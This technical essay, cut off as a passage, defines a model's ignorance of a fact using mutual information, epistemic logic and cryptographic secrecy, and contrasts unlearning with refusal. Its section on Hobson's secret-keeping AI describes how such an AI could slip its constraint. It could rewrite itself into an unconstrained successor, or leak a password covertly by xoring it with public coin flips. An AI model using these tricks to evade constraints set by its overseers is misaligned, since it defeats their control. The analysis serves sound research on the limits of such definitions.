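# When a learned model does not know a fact: definitions from information theory and epistemic logic

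## What it means for a model to know or not know something

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which a training process adjusts to fit data. A language model can report a patient's diagnosis because training left some trace of the diagnosis in those weights. Developers sometimes want the weights to hold no trace of a particular fact, such as a dangerous detail of chemistry or a password accidentally included in the training text. In information theory, which began with Claude Shannon's work in 1948, this absence means statistical independence between the model and the answer to a question, while in epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, it means an inability to rule answers out.

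Refusing to state a fact is different from not knowing it. Developers can train a chatbot to decline every question about a certain toxin. Its replies then contain nothing about the toxin, but the weights may have changed only slightly. Someone who rewords the request, or who has a copy of the weights and trains the model a little further, may still get the answer. A model whose training data never covered the toxin, or anything from which a chemist could work it out, may instead reply with fluent nonsense. Judged only by its replies, this model looks less safe than the one that refuses, but no rewording will reliably get the right answer from it.

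Researchers use "unlearning" to mean changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data or knowledge. A change that only makes the knowledge harder to elicit hides it instead. Distinguishing the two requires a definition of knowing that does not depend on what the model outputs when prompted.

### Measuring information about an answer

A fact is the true answer to a question that has a set of possible answers. Information theory has no measure for a single fact on its own, because probabilities require alternatives. It starts from an ensemble, a set of alternative worlds or training runs, each with a probability. A random variable takes a value in every member of the ensemble. The target variable, Y, is the answer the model should not know, and its values are the possible answers to the question. The model, M, is also a random variable, because different data or a different random seed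 would have produced different weights.

The entropy of Y measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone looks at the model:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one answer is certain. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University prove that the entropy of m possible answers is at most log₂ m, and that it reaches this maximum only when all of them are equally likely. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. If one answer has probability 0.9 and the other three share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 0.63 bits. No code can record the value of Y in fewer binary digits, on average, than the entropy of Y.

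The conditional entropy H(Y|M) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once the model is in view. The mutual information is the difference:

I(M;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|M) = Σ p(m,y) log₂ [ p(m,y) / (p(m) p(y)) ]

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which learning M reduces uncertainty about Y. The fraction inside the logarithm compares how often a model and an answer occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. M and Y are independent when this fraction equals 1 for every pair that can occur. Equivalently, p(y|m) = p(y), so seeing the model doesn't change the probability of any answer. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when M and Y are independent.

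Take the smallest possible case. Y is a fair coin toss, worth 1 bit, and a guess G matches it 90% of the time, whichever way the coin fell. After seeing the guess, an onlooker gives probability 0.9 to one side and 0.1 to the other. The uncertainty left over is h(0.1), where h is the binary entropy function,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

and h(0.1) is 0.47. The guess therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Bits do not grow in step with accuracy. A guess that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03 bits, and one that is right 99% of the time carries 0.92. A guess that is *wrong* 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits as well, since anyone who knows its habits can turn it round. Poor answers are therefore weak evidence of ignorance; a developer who trains a model to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question has left the information in place.

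Y and M are conditionally independent given a third variable B if they are independent within each group of worlds that share a value of B. The conditional mutual information, I(M;Y|B), is the mutual information within each group, averaged over the groups. Two variables can be independent without being conditionally independent, and vice versa. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, let M be the first result, B the second, and Y whether they match. M alone gives no information about Y, so I(M;Y) is 0 bits, but M and B together determine Y, so I(M;Y|B) is 1 bit. Conversely, the readings of two thermometers in one room rise and fall together over the year, but they are independent given the actual temperature, because the small error of one gives no information about the error of the other.

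### What later processing and good guesses imply

Suppose that an output O depends on Y only through the model M. Probabilists call this arrangement a Markov chain, Y → M → O, and it amounts to Y and O being conditionally independent given M. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(O;Y) ≤ I(M;Y)

No later processing of the model can add information about the target. The information that M and O jointly carry about Y equals both I(M;Y) + I(O;Y|M) and I(O;Y) + I(M;Y|O). The term I(O;Y|M) is zero by assumption and I(M;Y|O) cannot be negative, so I(M;Y) is at least as large as I(O;Y). The assumption fails if a user pastes the answer into the prompt or the model can look it up through a search tool. The output then has a route to Y that bypasses M, and the inequality no longer limits I(O;Y).

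Fano's inequality connects information with success at guessing. Let someone guess Y and err with probability e, and let there be m possible answers. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it as

H(Y|guess) ≤ h(e) + e log₂ (m − 1)

and explain it as a pair of questions. To find the true answer from the guess, ask whether the guess was right, which resolves an uncertainty of h(e). If it was wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, ask which of the other m − 1 answers is true, which costs at most log₂ (m − 1) bits. When all answers are equally likely beforehand, subtracting the bound from log₂ m gives the least mutual information that the guesser's accuracy allows. For a fair coin it is 1 − h(e), so the guess in the example above sits exactly on the bound. For four equally likely answers and 90% accuracy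 it is 1.37 bits out of 2.

Together the two inequalities make a test of a model's knowledge asymmetric. The observer is the person or program that tries to read the answer from the model, and the observer's guess is one more stage of processing. If any observer with no other source for the answer is right 90% of the time on a question with two equally likely answers, the model carries at least 0.53 bits about the answer. If an observer does no better than chance, this shows only that the observer's method extracted nothing, and another method might do better.

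High accuracy implies high information only when the answer was uncertain to begin with. If nine in ten patients do not have a disease, a program that always prints "no" is right 90% of the time, but its output carries no information about which patients have it. Fano's inequality gives the right result here. The initial uncertainty H(Y) is 0.47 bits, and the upper bound on the uncertainty left after seeing the output is also 0.47 bits, so the guaranteed information is zero.

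The inequality also limits how accurately a model can answer when little information has leaked into it. Scarlett and Cevher invert the two-answer form to obtain a minimum error rate for a given amount of information. For a question with two equally likely answers, 0.1 bits allow an accuracy of at most 68%, and 0.01 bits at most 56%. These limits apply to averages over the ensemble, so an individual model can exceed them. If one training run in a thousand memorises a random 10-bit code perfectly and the others learn nothing of it, the mutual information is only 0.01 bits, but the model from that run contains the whole code.

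Measurement also cannot show that mutual information is exactly zero. According to the Carnegie Mellon University notes, the obvious estimate, which puts observed frequencies into the formula, tends to be too high. For two independent variables with four values each, the true value is zero, but samples of 100 give an average estimate of about 0.065 bits.

### Possible worlds and the operator K

Epistemic logic describes knowledge without probabilities. Wang (2016), in *Beyond knowing that*, traces its modern form to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka, who treated knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty. A possible world is a complete way things might be. At any given world, the worlds that the agent has not ruled out are open to it. The formula Kφ, "the agent knows that φ", is true at a world exactly when φ is true in every world open to the agent there. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*,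 a 2025 paper on the logic of ignorance, gives the example of a person who is unsure whether the author of *Midnight's Children* is Salman Rushdie. At least two worlds are open to this person, one in which he is the author and one in which he is not. The person therefore knows neither the statement nor its negation, and so does not know *whether* the statement is true, in the sense used by Fan, Wang and van Ditmarsch (2013) in *Knowing Whether*.

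Computer scientists define the worlds open to an agent in a way that does not require anything like a mind, so the definition can apply to a neural network. In Halpern and O'Neill's *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, every agent has a local state, which contains all the information it has access to, and the worlds open to the agent are those in which its local state would be the same. An agent in this sense can be a person, a program or a set of weights. If M is the model's state, the model knows that φ when φ holds in every world that would have produced the same M.

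Knowing an answer takes more than knowing that there is one. Wang recalls Hintikka's distinction between K∃x(c = x) and ∃xK(c = x). If c is an account's password, K∃x(c = x) is true of anyone who knows that the account has a password. The formula ∃xK(c = x) is true only of someone who knows what the password is, which requires the same string to be the password in every world left open by what they know.

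A question divides the set of worlds into cells. *Algebras of Information. An Axiomatic Foundation* (2017) puts two worlds in the same cell when the question has the same answer in both. The cells do not overlap and together cover every world, so they form a partition with one cell per answer. A random variable partitions the ensemble in the same way, with one cell per value, and adds a probability for each cell. The target variable Y and the question behind it correspond only through this shared partition. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so relabeling the cells does not change it.

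The model's state M also partitions the worlds. The model knows the answer at a world if the cell of M's partition containing that world lies entirely within one cell of the answer partition. It knows the answer in every world of positive probability exactly when Y is a function of M on those worlds, or equivalently when H(Y|M) = 0. The logical and information-theoretic definitions therefore agree on when the model's knowledge of the answer is complete.

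*Lattices and Their Consistent Quantification* (2017) uses the example of asking whether someone selected an apple, a banana, a cantaloupe or a date. If all four are equally likely, the answer provides 2 bits of information. The coarser question "an apple or not?" groups the other three fruits together, and its answer provides on average h(1/4) = 0.81 of those 2 bits.

Ordinary usage recognises kinds of ignorance that partitions capture less easily. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, distinguish not knowing whether something is true from *disbelieving ignorance*, in which the agent believes the opposite of the truth. A model that confidently names the wrong fruit seems to be an example of the second kind. Over an ensemble, the information in its statement depends on how the statement varies with the truth. The statement carries no information if the model names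 the banana whatever the person chose, but it identifies the apple if the model names the banana when, and only when, the person chose the apple.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo also argue that an agent can be ignorant because it does not grasp what a statement is about. Their example, adapted from Robert Stalnaker, is William III of England, who had views on avoiding war with France but no concept of nuclear war. Adding "and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war" to a sentence does not change the worlds in which it is true, so standard possible-worlds logic treats the two sentences alike. Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore add a separate condition on the topics that the agent grasps. The standard logic also assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. This assumption causes problems when finding the answer requires a long computation.

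### Three grades of ignorance

An agent can have some information about an answer without knowing it. Three grades of ignorance are enough for most purposes. An agent *does not know the answer* if at least two answers remain possible for it. It *rules out no answer* if every answer remains possible. It *has no information* if its evidence leaves the probability of each answer unchanged.

An agent with no information about a question rules out no answer, and an agent that rules out no answer does not know the answer. The proof assumes that the question has at least two answers and that each has positive probability in the ensemble. Let m be the agent's state, and call an answer possible if its probability given m is above zero. If the agent has no information, then p(y|m) = p(y) > 0 for every answer y, so every answer is possible. If every answer is possible, then at least two are, so the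 agent does not know the answer.

The converse of each implication is false. Suppose a tip eliminates one of the three wrong fruits, chosen at random. Three equally likely fruits remain, so the uncertainty drops from 2 bits to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The agent has ruled something out and gained 0.42 bits, but it still does not know the answer. Suppose instead that the tip names a fruit, the right one 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The agent can't rule out any fruit, but its probabilities have changed substantially.

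| Evidence about the fruit | Answers still possible | Average information | Highest grade of ignorance that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 bits | has no information |
| A tip that is right 70% of the time | 4 | 0.64 bits | rules out no answer |
| A tip that strikes out one wrong fruit | 3 | 0.42 bits | does not know the answer |
| The fruit itself | 1 | 2 bits | none |

The unreliable tip meets a stricter grade of ignorance than the tip that strikes out a fruit, yet it carries more information. So except when the information is zero, the grades do not rank agents by how much they have learned. The mismatch can be extreme. In an example from Halpern and O'Neill's work on secrecy, Bob types a random word and the system shows it to Alice, but occasionally a cosmic ray makes the system show her a random word instead. If there are 1,000 words and a ray strikes in one transmission out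 of 100, Alice can never rule out any word. But her probability for the word on her screen rises from 0.001 to 0.99, and she has 9.79 of the 9.97 bits of information about what Bob typed.

The grades closely resemble definitions used in the study of anonymity. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, call an action minimally anonymous if the observer is not certain who did it, and totally anonymous if, for all the observer knows, anybody else could have done it. They prove that total anonymity implies minimal anonymity when there are enough candidates and only one of them can have acted. Their conditional anonymity requires that the observer's probabilities for who acted stay what they were before, given only that somebody acted. It does not require these probabilities to be equal. If someone gives $5 million anonymously to Cornell University, rich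 people with known ties to Cornell were likelier donors from the start. Anonymous giving cannot change that, so the donor can reasonably ask only that the observer learn nothing further. Having no information is likewise compatible with a very good guess, if that guess was available without the model.

The assumption of at least two possible answers is needed because, with only one, every agent both "has no information" and knows the answer. Halpern and O'Neill note that if only one person ever performs the action, conditional anonymity holds trivially and minimal anonymity may fail.

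### Choices every definition must make

Halpern and O'Neill suggest that any definition of hidden information should specify what must stay hidden, from whom, and how well. The grades of ignorance cover how well. For a learned model, specifying the other two requires four choices. When two people disagree about whether a model knows something, it is often only because they made these choices differently.

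A tester may examine a model's weights, its hidden states (the internal activations computed between input and output), or only its outputs. Hidden states and outputs are computed from the weights and the prompt, so if the weights are independent of the answer Y and the prompts carry no information about it, the hidden states and outputs are independent of Y too. Independent outputs do not guarantee independent weights, because a chatbot that gives the same refusal in every world has outputs independent of Y even if its weights contain the answer. Similarly, hidden states in an early layer can be independent of Y when the outputs are not, because the weights of later layers can add information about Y.

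A definition also needs an ensemble, meaning a set of alternatives and their probabilities. For a password from a random generator, the natural alternatives are all the passwords the generator might have produced. For the capital of France, it is much less clear what should vary, and if nothing does, the mutual information is zero even when the model answers "Paris". Even when the alternatives are settled, their probabilities may be unknown. Halpern and O'Neill observe that a teenager and an adult type different strings with different frequencies, so they require secrecy under every distribution in a specified set.

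A definition also needs an observer with stated access and computing power. Mutual information does not account for the computation needed to extract a fact. An encrypted message can carry full information about its contents for anyone with enough ciphertext and unlimited time, yet be useless to everyone else. Halpern and O'Neill make the same point about the ordinary notion of knowledge, and propose replacing it with a computational one when the observer has limited resources.

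The last choice is the observer's background knowledge B, which can change the result in either direction. The relevant quantity is then I(M;Y|B) rather than I(M;Y). A model that contains only the first of the two coins passes a test for not knowing Y if the observer knows nothing else, but fails it completely if the observer has seen the second coin. If B already includes the answer, I(M;Y|B) is zero for every model, even one that outputs the answer when asked.

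## Keeping a password secret from an observer

A password from a random generator is a convenient first case because the generator's design fixes the ensemble of possible strings and their probabilities. The observer is anyone who sees something connected with the password, such as an encrypted copy, a login screen, or the behaviour of an AI system that watched the owner type. Cryptographers define secrecy from this observer as statistical independence between the password and what the observer sees. Computer security researchers have also defined it by what the observer can rule out, but some simple systems satisfy that definition while revealing the password almost completely.

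### Perfect secrecy and the one-time pad

*Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (Shannon, 1949) describes a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key. The sender picks a key at random, applies its transformation to the message and sends the resulting cryptogram, which an enemy may intercept. The receiver has the key and reverses the transformation. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the family and the probability of each key, and lacks only the key itself. The protection therefore comes entirely from the other keys the sender might have chosen, since an enemy could simply reverse the transformation if there were only one.

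Let Y be the password and C the cryptogram. The system has *perfect secrecy* if

p(y|c) = p(y)

for every password y and every cryptogram c, whatever the prior probabilities p(y) may be. This is the strictest grade of ignorance: the enemy has no information, and I(C;Y) is zero. Bayes' theorem gives p(y|c) = p(y) p(c|y) / p(c), so for passwords of positive probability the condition is equivalent to

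p(c|y) = p(c).

The second form does not include the probabilities of the passwords, so a designer can check it from the keys alone. The designer confirms that the total probability of the keys that turn a password into c is the same for every password.

The one-time pad meets this condition, and a one-bit example shows how. Let the password be a bit A that equals 1 with probability q, and let the key B be a fair coin toss independent of A. The cryptogram is C = A xor B, which is 0 if A and B agree and 1 if they differ.

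| A | B | C = A xor B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − q)/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (1 − q)/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | q/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | q/2 |

C equals 1 with probability (1 − q)/2 + q/2 = 1/2. Given C = 1, the probability that A = 1 is (q/2)/(1/2) = q, the same as before observing C. The same holds for C = 0, so I(C;A) = 0 for every q. The key B is also independent of A, so I(B;A) = 0. But B and C together determine A, because A = B xor C, so I(C;A|B) = H(A). The calculation is the same as for the two coins in the previous section.

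The key bit B must be equally likely to be 0 or 1. If B equals 1 90% of the time and q is 1/2, then C differs from A 90% of the time and carries 0.53 bits about A, like the unreliable guess discussed earlier. The sender must also use each key bit only once. If the same B encrypts two bits A and A′, the enemy can compute C xor C′, which equals A xor A′, and so learns whether the two bits match.

For a longer password the sender repeats the procedure bit by bit, with as many key bits as password bits. Shannon proved that no cleverer system avoids this cost when the prior is arbitrary: perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Take any cryptogram that can occur. Every password must be able to produce it, since otherwise the enemy could rule that password out. And each password needs a different key to do so, because a reversible transformation cannot send two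 passwords to the same cryptogram. In terms of entropy, C and the key together determine Y, so

H(Y) = H(Y|C) ≤ H(key|C) ≤ H(key).

The key must be at least as uncertain as the password it hides.

Shannon also calculated what happens when the key is too short. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter of a text by the same amount, so it has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random, took the letters "creas" from the word "increases", and tabulated what an enemy who knew only the statistics of English would believe after intercepting each successive enciphered letter. After one letter, the enemy's probabilities are just the letter frequencies of English, and for a one-letter message the cipher is perfect. Over the five letters, the probability of the true reading rises from 0.03 to 0.04, 0.11, 0.37 and finally 1, while the remaining uncertainty falls from 4.1 bits to 3.2, 2.0, 0.9 and 0. At four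 letters, a false reading still has a probability of 0.63. Shannon treats this set of probabilities as the enemy's knowledge at each stage, so that knowledge can grow substantially long before the enemy is certain of anything.

### Secrecy as what the observer cannot rule out

Halpern and O'Neill build a definition of secrecy on possible worlds, and they include time from the start. A *global state* of a system lists the local state of every agent, together with the state of the environment. A *run* assigns a global state to each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and so describes one complete possible history. A *point* is a pair (r,m) of a run and a time. If r_i(m) is the local state of agent i at that point, the points open to the agent are

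K_i(r,m) = { (r′,m′) : r′_i(m′) = r_i(m) },

and the earlier definition of knowledge applies with these points in place of worlds.

Let Bob own a password and let Alice be the observer. Bob maintains *total secrecy* with respect to Alice if, for all points (r,m) and (r′,m′),

K_Alice(r,m) ∩ K_Bob(r′,m′) ≠ ∅.

Total secrecy means that every local state Alice can be in is compatible with every local state Bob can be in. Suppose Bob's state is the bit A and Alice's is the cryptogram C. With a random key, each of the four combinations of A and C occurs in some run, so Bob has total secrecy. If the key were always 0, only two combinations would occur, and Alice could read A directly from C.

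Total secrecy is usually too strong a requirement because it protects everything in Bob's local state. For example, if Bob can read Alice's messages, their states are correlated and total secrecy fails, even if Alice learns nothing that matters. Halpern and O'Neill therefore allow a function f that picks out the part of Bob's state worth protecting. Bob maintains total f-secrecy if every value of f is compatible with every local state of Alice. When f is the password, total f-secrecy means that Alice has the middle grade of ignorance, "rules out no answer", at every point of the system.

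Another difficulty arises when Alice and Bob both know the time, because Alice can then rule out every state of Bob's that belongs to another time. *Synchronous secrecy* avoids this by comparing only states that occur at the same time. *Run-based secrecy* instead requires that, whatever Alice's state, each of Bob's states occurs at some time, past, present or future, in a run she considers possible. Halpern and O'Neill prove that the two notions agree when the agents always know the time and have perfect recall, meaning that each agent's local state preserves the agent's history.

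Synchronous secrecy and run-based secrecy can differ when an agent forgets. In an example with two runs, Alice's state reveals at time 0 which run she is in, while Bob's state is the same in both. From time 1 onwards, Bob's state differs between the runs and Alice's does not. Alice might, for instance, see today which password the generator will issue tomorrow, then forget it overnight. Synchronous secrecy holds because she never knows anything about Bob's current state. Run-based secrecy fails because, before she forgot, she could rule out one of the passwords. Halpern and O'Neill conclude that a proof of secrecy should assume perfect recall instead of trusting agents to forget. A developer who edits a trained model to make it forget a fact cannot follow this advice. The definition must then apply to the model's state after the edit, and anyone who kept a copy of the old weights counts as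 a different observer.

The definition descends from David Sutherland's *nondeducibility* (1986). As the lecture slides in Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* describe it, Sutherland treated each possible execution of a system as a possible world, and an *information function* as anything that assigns a value to each world. No information flows between two information functions g and h if, for all worlds w and w′, there is a world w″ with

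g(w″) = g(w) and h(w″) = h(w′).

So any value of g can occur with any value of h. Total f-secrecy is the case where the worlds are the points of the system, g is Alice's local state and h is f. In *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), McLean translated the condition into probabilities. If a secret value and an observation each have positive probability, the secret value must still have positive probability given the observation.

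Nondeducibility is symmetric in g and h, and McLean objected that it therefore captures the sharing of information rather than its flow. In one of his examples, an ordinary user chooses a number from a set, and the system shows it to a privileged user, who must choose a different number. The ordinary user can now rule out one value of the privileged user's choice, so nondeducibility fails. McLean considers the system secure because the information travelled from the ordinary user to the privileged one. His objection seems right as a criticism of a security policy, but a test for ignorance should count what the ordinary user knows about the other's choice, whatever the cause. With 1,000 equally likely numbers, that is about 0.0014 bits. The cause matters when someone wants to assign blame for a leak or prevent one.

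Halpern and O'Neill also characterise secrecy by what the observer never knows. A statement is *Bob-local* if its truth depends only on Bob's local state, as with "Bob's password begins with k". Bob maintains total secrecy with respect to Alice exactly when she always considers possible every Bob-local statement that is true at some point of the system. Equivalently, she never knows a Bob-local statement unless it is true at every point.

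To prove this, suppose that Bob has total secrecy and that some Bob-local statement is true at a point. Alice's present state is compatible with Bob's state at that point, so Bob is in that state at some point she considers possible, and the statement is true there. Conversely, if secrecy fails, some state of Alice's is incompatible with some state of Bob's. When she is in that state, she knows that Bob is not in the incompatible one, which is a Bob-local fact.

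This version shows why a login screen cannot satisfy the definition. When the screen rejects "tiger", the person typing learns that the password is not "tiger". Halpern and O'Neill call password checking the canonical example of a system that has to release some information. The characterisation by statements suggests that the designer can list the statements that the observer must always consider possible and leave out those the system has to reveal.

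The protection covers only local statements. Suppose Bob holds the password bit A, a third agent, Carol, holds the key B, and Alice sees C = 1. Alice then knows that A and B differ. That is in some sense a fact about Bob's password, but its truth also depends on Carol's state, so it is not Bob-local, and both Bob's and Carol's secrecy are intact. If we treat Bob and Carol as one agent whose state is the pair (A,B), that agent has no secrecy, since Alice has ruled out two of its four states. Halpern and O'Neill acknowledge that their definition does not protect against this kind of correlation, and say they could not find any harm in it in their own example. With the pad, the correlation does cause harm if Alice later meets Carol. The definition accounts for this danger only when the modelled system includes runs in which they meet.

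### The probabilistic version

The probabilistic definition uses a probability distribution over the runs. Bob maintains *run-based probabilistic secrecy* if the conditional probability of each of his local states, given Alice's local state, is the same for every local state Alice can have.

This amounts to independence. If p(y|s) is the same number for every state s that Alice can be in, then its average over her states, which is p(y), is that number too. Halpern and O'Neill prove the full equivalence for systems in which the agents know the time or have perfect recall. Probabilistic secrecy is therefore symmetric, so if Alice learns nothing about Bob, then Bob learns nothing about Alice. It can also be characterised by statements. In a system with clocks, for each Bob-local statement and each time, Alice's probability for the statement must be the same in every run.

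A modeller often doesn't know how Bob chose his password, and so has no prior. Halpern and O'Neill handle this with the idea of *evidence*. Suppose a coin that may be fair or double-headed lands heads 1,000 times. This result has probability 1 if the coin is double-headed and 1/2^1000 if it is fair, so it is overwhelming evidence that the coin is double-headed. The probability that the coin is double-headed still depends on how rare such coins are. Alice obtains *no evidence* about Bob's choice if each thing she might observe has the same probability whatever he chose, which is again Shannon's condition p(c|y) = p(c). Halpern and O'Neill show that, given clocks or perfect recall on Alice's part, this condition holds exactly when Bob's choice is secret under every prior that makes his choice independent of hers.

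### A report that is right nine times in ten

Suppose that Bob has a random four-digit PIN and that a faulty screen shows Alice a four-digit number. The screen shows the true PIN with probability 0.9, and otherwise one of the other 9,999 numbers at random. As in the cosmic-ray example, Alice can rule out nothing, so Bob has total f-secrecy, but her probability for the number on the screen rises from 0.0001 to 0.9. The mutual information is

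log₂ 10,000 − h(0.1) − 0.1 log₂ 9,999 = 11.49 bits

out of 13.29. If a cash machine allows three attempts, her chance of getting in rises from 0.03% to just over 90%.

Repeated reports widen the gap. If a second, independent report from the screen agrees with the first, the chance that both are wrong is about one in 800,000. Further reports can bring her uncertainty arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite number of them rules out even one PIN, so the possible-worlds definition still counts the system as secret.

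A rejected guess shows the opposite mismatch, because it violates total f-secrecy by ruling out one PIN for certain, yet the outcome of one guess carries only 0.0015 bits on average. The three attempts at the cash machine carry 0.0044 bits in total. Halpern and O'Neill suggest that designers who cannot achieve independence could set an upper limit on the mutual information instead. A limit of 0.01 bits would sensibly permit the cash machine and forbid the faulty screen.

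Halpern and O'Neill derive both definitions from a general one that can represent uncertainty with any *plausibility measure*, a function that never gives a set of worlds a lower value than any of its subsets. If the only values are "impossible" and "possible", the general definition becomes the possible-worlds definition, and if the values are probabilities, it becomes independence. Halpern and O'Neill also propose a scale with three degrees: impossible, possible but very unlikely, and possible and likely. The faulty screen would fail the general definition on that scale, because a given PIN would be likely after one display and very unlikely after another. Someone would have to decide where "very unlikely" begins, but would not need exact probabilities for everything.

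### An AI that acts as if it did not know the password

So far the password has reached the observer through a channel with fixed behaviour. Donald Hobson (2021), in *Policy restrictions and Secret keeping AI*, a short and avowedly rough post, applied the independence condition to a system that chooses what to do. He describes an AI by its *policy*, which assigns to each possible world w a probability π(a|w) for each action a. Some policies are physically impossible, because they would require the AI to respond to things it has not observed. Among the rest, a *secret-keeping AI* may use only policies whose actions have no mutual information with the secret, and from these it picks the one with the highest expected utility. In the notation used above, the probability

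p(a|y) = Σ p(w|y) π(a|w),

summed over all worlds, must be the same for every value y of the secret.

The AI's action takes the place of Shannon's cryptogram. Such an AI cannot use Bob's password even if it watches him type it. The password may well remain in its memory, hidden rather than removed.

The probabilities p(w|y) cause more trouble. In Shannon's system, the randomness comes from a key that the sender generates, so the sender controls its distribution. In Hobson's scheme, the rest of the world serves as the key, and its distribution is whatever prior the designer gave the AI. If people often use their dog's name as a password, under a realistic prior any action that depends on the name of Bob's dog also depends on his password, so the AI must act as if it did not know the dog's name.

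Hobson's burglar example shows that the prior can determine whether an AI may act on what it sees. The secret is the three-digit code of a door lock. In every world that the AI considers, a burglar tries the codes from 0 upwards, stops on getting in, and gives up after 500. The burglar is then inside exactly when the code is 500 or less. If the AI calls the police about the intruder, it reveals which half of the range contains the code, or about 1 of its 9.97 bits, so it must behave as if it had seen no one. Suppose the actual house stays the same, but the AI also considers equally probable worlds in which the burglar starts at 999 and works down to 501. For every code, the chance that the burglar got in is now 1/2. The burglar's presence is therefore no longer correlated with the code, and the AI may call the police.

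In another of Hobson's examples, the secret is the design of a superweapon, and most of the worlds in the prior are "flatlands" with entirely different physics, where a superweapon would work on different principles. An onlooker who sees any sign that the AI understands ordinary physics learns that this world is not a flatland, which is information about the weapon. The AI therefore has to conceal its knowledge of elementary physics. Shannon had raised a similar worry about prior probabilities in cryptography. They are clear for draws from an urn but perhaps meaningless for an intercepted message between Martian invaders. He thought that in practical cryptography only extreme errors in them would matter much. Hobson's cases are less reassuring, because adding one kind of burglar is enough to make a forbidden action permitted.

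Passwords suit the scheme better than most secrets because people can make them random. Hobson proposes choosing the secret with a quantum random number generator and giving the AI a prior under which every possible value is equally probable. If the number then stays in a vault, nothing else in the world correlates with it and the AI can act normally. But anything people change according to the number becomes partly invisible to the AI. For example, if a stranger tries "tiger" on Bob's account, the result depends on the password, so the AI must respond the same way whether the attempt succeeds or fails. Hobson also suggests the scheme for secrets that are whole subjects, such as human psychology, which can't be randomised in this way.

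Hobson points out that a secret-keeping AI can also easily evade the condition if it can rewrite its own program. It can turn itself into an ordinary AI that doesn't yet know the secret but is free to learn it. The condition permits this because the decision to rewrite can be the same in every world, so it carries no information about the secret. The successor's later actions depend on the secret, but the condition no longer restricts them.

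### Why independence of the actions is too weak

After writing the post, Hobson added another objection, in which the AI uses a one-time pad to leak the password. The AI watches a public sequence of coin flips, B, and writes down C = A xor B, where A is the password as a string of bits. C is independent of A, so the policy is allowed. But anyone who also saw the coin flips can compute B xor C and read the password. The policy remains allowed as long as the AI doesn't also write down B, because its actions together would then contain A. Hobson observes that a source of randomness at the input and an xor at the output are enough to turn any secret-keeping AI back into a normal one.

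The repaired burglar example has the same defect. The burglar gets in if the code is in the lower half of the range and the search went up, or if the code is in the upper half and the search went down. Any two of these facts (which half contains the code, which way the search went, and whether the burglar got in) therefore determine the third. The extra worlds made the burglar's success independent of the code by turning the search direction into a key. A neighbour who saw the burglar start at 999 needs only the AI's call to the police to learn which half contains the code.

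Halpern and O'Neill discuss a system, originally due to Wittbold and Johnson, that uses the same arithmetic. A privileged user sees a random bit and then enters a bit of her own, and the system shows the xor of the two to an ordinary user. The output alone does not reveal her entry, because either entry could have produced it. A malicious program on the privileged side can still send the ordinary user a bit x. If the random bit is y, the program enters x xor y, and the output is x. This works because the random bit is the key, and the program has access to it before choosing the entry. Wittbold and Johnson's remedy was to keep the privileged user's *strategy* secret, by requiring that the ordinary user be unable to rule out any strategy she might be following.

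Hobson's suggested remedy is to strengthen the independence condition. The AI's output should carry no information about the secret even when conditioned on an arbitrary function of its input. If X is the input, O the output and g any function, the requirement is

I(O;Y|g(X)) = 0 for every g.

When g is constant, this is the original condition. When g(X) is the coin flips B, the condition excludes the xor trick, because I(C;A|B) = H(A).

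Taken literally, the requirement excludes nearly everything else too. Suppose the AI sees a one-bit password A and a one-bit weather report Z, which is independent of A and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the AI repeats Z, its output alone reveals nothing about the password. But let g(X) = A xor Z. Anyone who knew g(X) could combine it with the weather report to obtain A, so I(Z;A|g(X)) = H(A), and the AI may not report the weather. The argument generalizes. If two inputs imply different probabilities for the secret, let g(X) indicate only whether the input is one of those two. Each output must then be equally probable under both inputs, or it would help to tell them apart. Every other input implies different probabilities for the secret from at least one of these two, so the output must have the same distribution for all inputs. An AI whose input carries any information about the secret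 would therefore have to ignore its input completely.

The trouble comes from functions such as A xor Z, which nobody outside the AI is in a position to know. A workable condition limits g to what observers can actually see. Let V be the public part of the input, such as the coin flips, and suppose that V is independent of the secret. It is then enough to require I(O;Y|V) = 0. By the chain rule for mutual information,

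I(O,V;Y) = I(V;Y) + I(O;Y|V) = 0,

so the output and the public input *together* carry no information about the secret, and neither does the output combined with any function of V. The weather report passes this test and the xor trick fails it.

McLean had made a similar correction in 1990. He first required that what a low-level user sees now be independent of the preceding high-level state. He then noticed that the user might combine this observation with an earlier one, so he made the requirement conditional on the earlier observation. In his setting, the designer knows which observations the user has had. A designer who applies the condition to an AI has to decide what to include in V. If the AI has seen a sequence of coin flips that the designer believed to be private, anyone else who saw them can still read the password.

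## Making a logical agent forget a proposition

Logicians have studied how to remove a proposition from what an idealised agent knows, representing its knowledge as a set of sentences or a set of possible worlds. This is different from keeping a secret, because an AI that withholds a password can still have it in memory. The idealised agent learns a sentence by ruling out the worlds in which that sentence is false. To forget it, the agent has to restore some of those worlds, and its knowledge alone does not determine which ones.

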